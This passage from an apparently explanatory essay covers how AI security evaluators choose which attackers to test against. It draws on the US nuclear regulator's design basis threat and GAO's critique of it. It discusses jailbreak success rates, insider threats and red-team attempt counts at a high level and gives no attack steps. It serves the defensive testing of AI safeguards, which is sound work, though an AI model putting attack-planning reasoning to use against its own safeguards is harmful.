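The evaluators could have avoided this mistake without testing insiders. The chance of success can't exceed 100%, so insiders add at most 0.1 × $50 million = $5 million. That puts the total between $8 million and $13 million, so the evaluators can't yet say whether the system meets the limit. This range still depends on guesses about how often insiders attack and how much harm they do, but writing those guesses down lets other people question them.

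### When attempts aren't independent

The figure of 63% assumes that each novice succeeds or fails independently of the others, which is often false. Suppose all 500 novices copy the same jailbreak from a website, and there is a 0.2% chance that it works. The chance of at least one success is then only 0.2%, but if the jailbreak works, all 500 novices succeed.

The average is one success a year in both cases, so the expected harm is the same if each success does the same damage. But a developer might cope with one incident a year and be overwhelmed by 500 at once. The developer should therefore look at the worst plausible year as well as the average.

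Strong attackers' outcomes can also be correlated. If two skilled groups each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51% when their attempts are independent. If they buy the same software flaw from the same seller, and it either works for both or fails for both, that chance is only 30%.

An attempt can also change the chance that later ones succeed. Attackers may learn from each other's failures, which raises that chance, while defenders may fix the weakness, which lowers it. Herley asks why a program that finds dozens of victims in one day should find dozens more the next. It may have already reached most of the people with that weakness, so multiplying the first day's total by 365 could greatly overestimate the year's harm.

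### How US nuclear regulators choose the attacker

AI developers mostly choose for themselves which attackers to plan for. Owners of US nuclear power plants don't, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets a design basis threat for them. (Y-12, the weapons plant that the activists entered, belongs to the government and comes under a different agency.)

The design basis threat specifies the number, training, weapons and tactics of the attackers a nuclear plant must be able to stop. Most details are secret. According to GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), the public version described several well-trained attackers with hand-carried weapons and help from an insider. The NRC wrote the first design basis threat in the late 1970s. It added vehicle bombs after the World Trade Center bombing and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant, both in 1993. In April 2003, in response to the September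 11 attacks, it increased the number of attackers and the size of the vehicle bomb.

Nuclear plants don't have to defend against every possible attack. A 1967 rule exempts them from defending against an "enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or another person. NRC officials told GAO that the rule was a response to fears that Cuba might attack a reactor in Florida. The 2003 design basis threat also left out attacks from the air. The NRC considered some of these threats mainly the federal government's responsibility. If an AI developer excludes attacks by states from its security standard, there may be no one else responsible for stopping them.

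The design basis threat also limited the mock attacks used to test each plant, because the attackers could use only the numbers, weapons and tactics it listed. GAO concluded that a plant's ability to withstand a real attack was essentially limited to attacks that resembled the design basis threat.

GAO found the NRC's overall method for setting the threat logical but criticised how it made some of the 2003 decisions. NRC staff who analysed terrorist threats sent a draft to the nuclear industry and collected its objections while still working on the analysis. The industry argued that defending against one weapon would cost $1 million to $7 million per site, plus up to $2 million a year. It also said some plants didn't have enough land to keep the proposed vehicle bomb at a safe distance. The staff then reduced the bomb to the size the industry had suggested and removed several weapons from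 the draft.

The NRC's commissioners removed two more weapons from the agency's list that the staff thought terrorists could plausibly use. They considered what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to stop, but had no explicit criteria for deciding this. The Department of Energy used similar intelligence for its comparable sites, but its list included weapons that the NRC's did not.

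The NRC replied that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence, not simply from the industry's objections. It said it had consulted the industry during the analysis to save time after September 11, and had since returned to doing the analysis first. It also argued that detailed criteria could restrict the commissioners too much, and that the commissioners already explained their decisions in their voting records.

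GAO wasn't convinced by the NRC's explanation, because the voting records showed that commissioners had used different criteria. GAO usually described only an "appearance" of industry influence, but it also concluded that the staff had made changes the industry wanted when the intelligence had not changed. This makes the explanation hard to accept in full.

GAO objected to the NRC mixing up what attackers could do with what plants should have to stop, not to its considering cost. AI developers could easily make the same mistake. A developer that can't afford to stop a certain attack should say so, instead of assuming that attackers are too weak to carry it out.

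The NRC later assigned the initial evaluation of feedback to a different branch, GAO reported in a follow-up. Congress had meanwhile told the NRC to consider 12 factors, including attackers with sophisticated knowledge of how a plant operates, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). A March 2007 rule added cyberattacks, among other threats, and clarified that the 1967 exemption covered attacks that typically only foreign militaries could carry out. GAO counted its recommendation on criteria as implemented, although this clarification doesn't provide a way to decide which other attacks are too much for private guards.

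The dispute over realism returned in 2026. NRC (2026) proposed making its security rules less prescriptive and more "responsive to credible risks". It estimated that the change would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years. The NRC's chairman said the existing rules reflected the threats and technologies of the past. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the proposal would allow plant owners to dramatically weaken their protection against terrorists. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same presidential order.

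### Checks an evaluator can run

An evaluator can improve a test without settling whether to assume worst-case or realistic attackers. One way is to test several classes of attacker, none of which is stronger than another in every respect, such as a crowd of novices, a well-funded outside team and an insider. The evaluator can reasonably skip a weaker class if the testers had at least as much access and skill as that class, tried its methods, and almost never succeeded.

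The more attempts a developer expects, the less likely each one must be to succeed. If a developer expects 500 independent attempts and will accept a 5% chance that any of them succeeds, each attempt can have only about a 0.01% chance. To show this with 95% confidence, a red team would need roughly 29,000 attempts without a success. Human testers are unlikely to manage that many, so the developer would need automated attacks or a way to limit the harm when an attack succeeds.

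Evaluators should also list every attacker class they exclude and explain why, since skipping insiders for lack of time is very different from skipping them because nobody has access. For each excluded class, they should state who, if anyone, is responsible for stopping those attackers and give a rough upper limit on the harm one could do.

Varying the attacker's assumed budget also helps. Suppose two defences both withstand an attacker with $10,000, but one fails at $12,000 and the other holds until $200,000. A test at $10,000 would make them look equally good. If evaluators report the lowest budget at which an attack succeeded, readers who disagree about what a realistic attacker can spend can still use the results. The NRC approved a similar way of testing against stronger attackers in the 2000s, when it let plants that clearly won their first two mock attacks volunteer for one that went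 beyond the design basis threat.

Finally, evaluators should revise their attacker classes after incidents, including those at other companies. The NRC's staff asked useful questions when deciding whether a new ability belonged in the design basis threat: what kind of group had shown it, how often, whether others could buy it, and how well protected the target had been.

If evaluators add attackers and protections but never remove any, they will end up with the growing list Herley warns about. They could decide in advance what evidence would justify a removal. For example, a developer might drop a login check if red teams at several budgets, including some that start with a stolen password, do no better when the check is removed.
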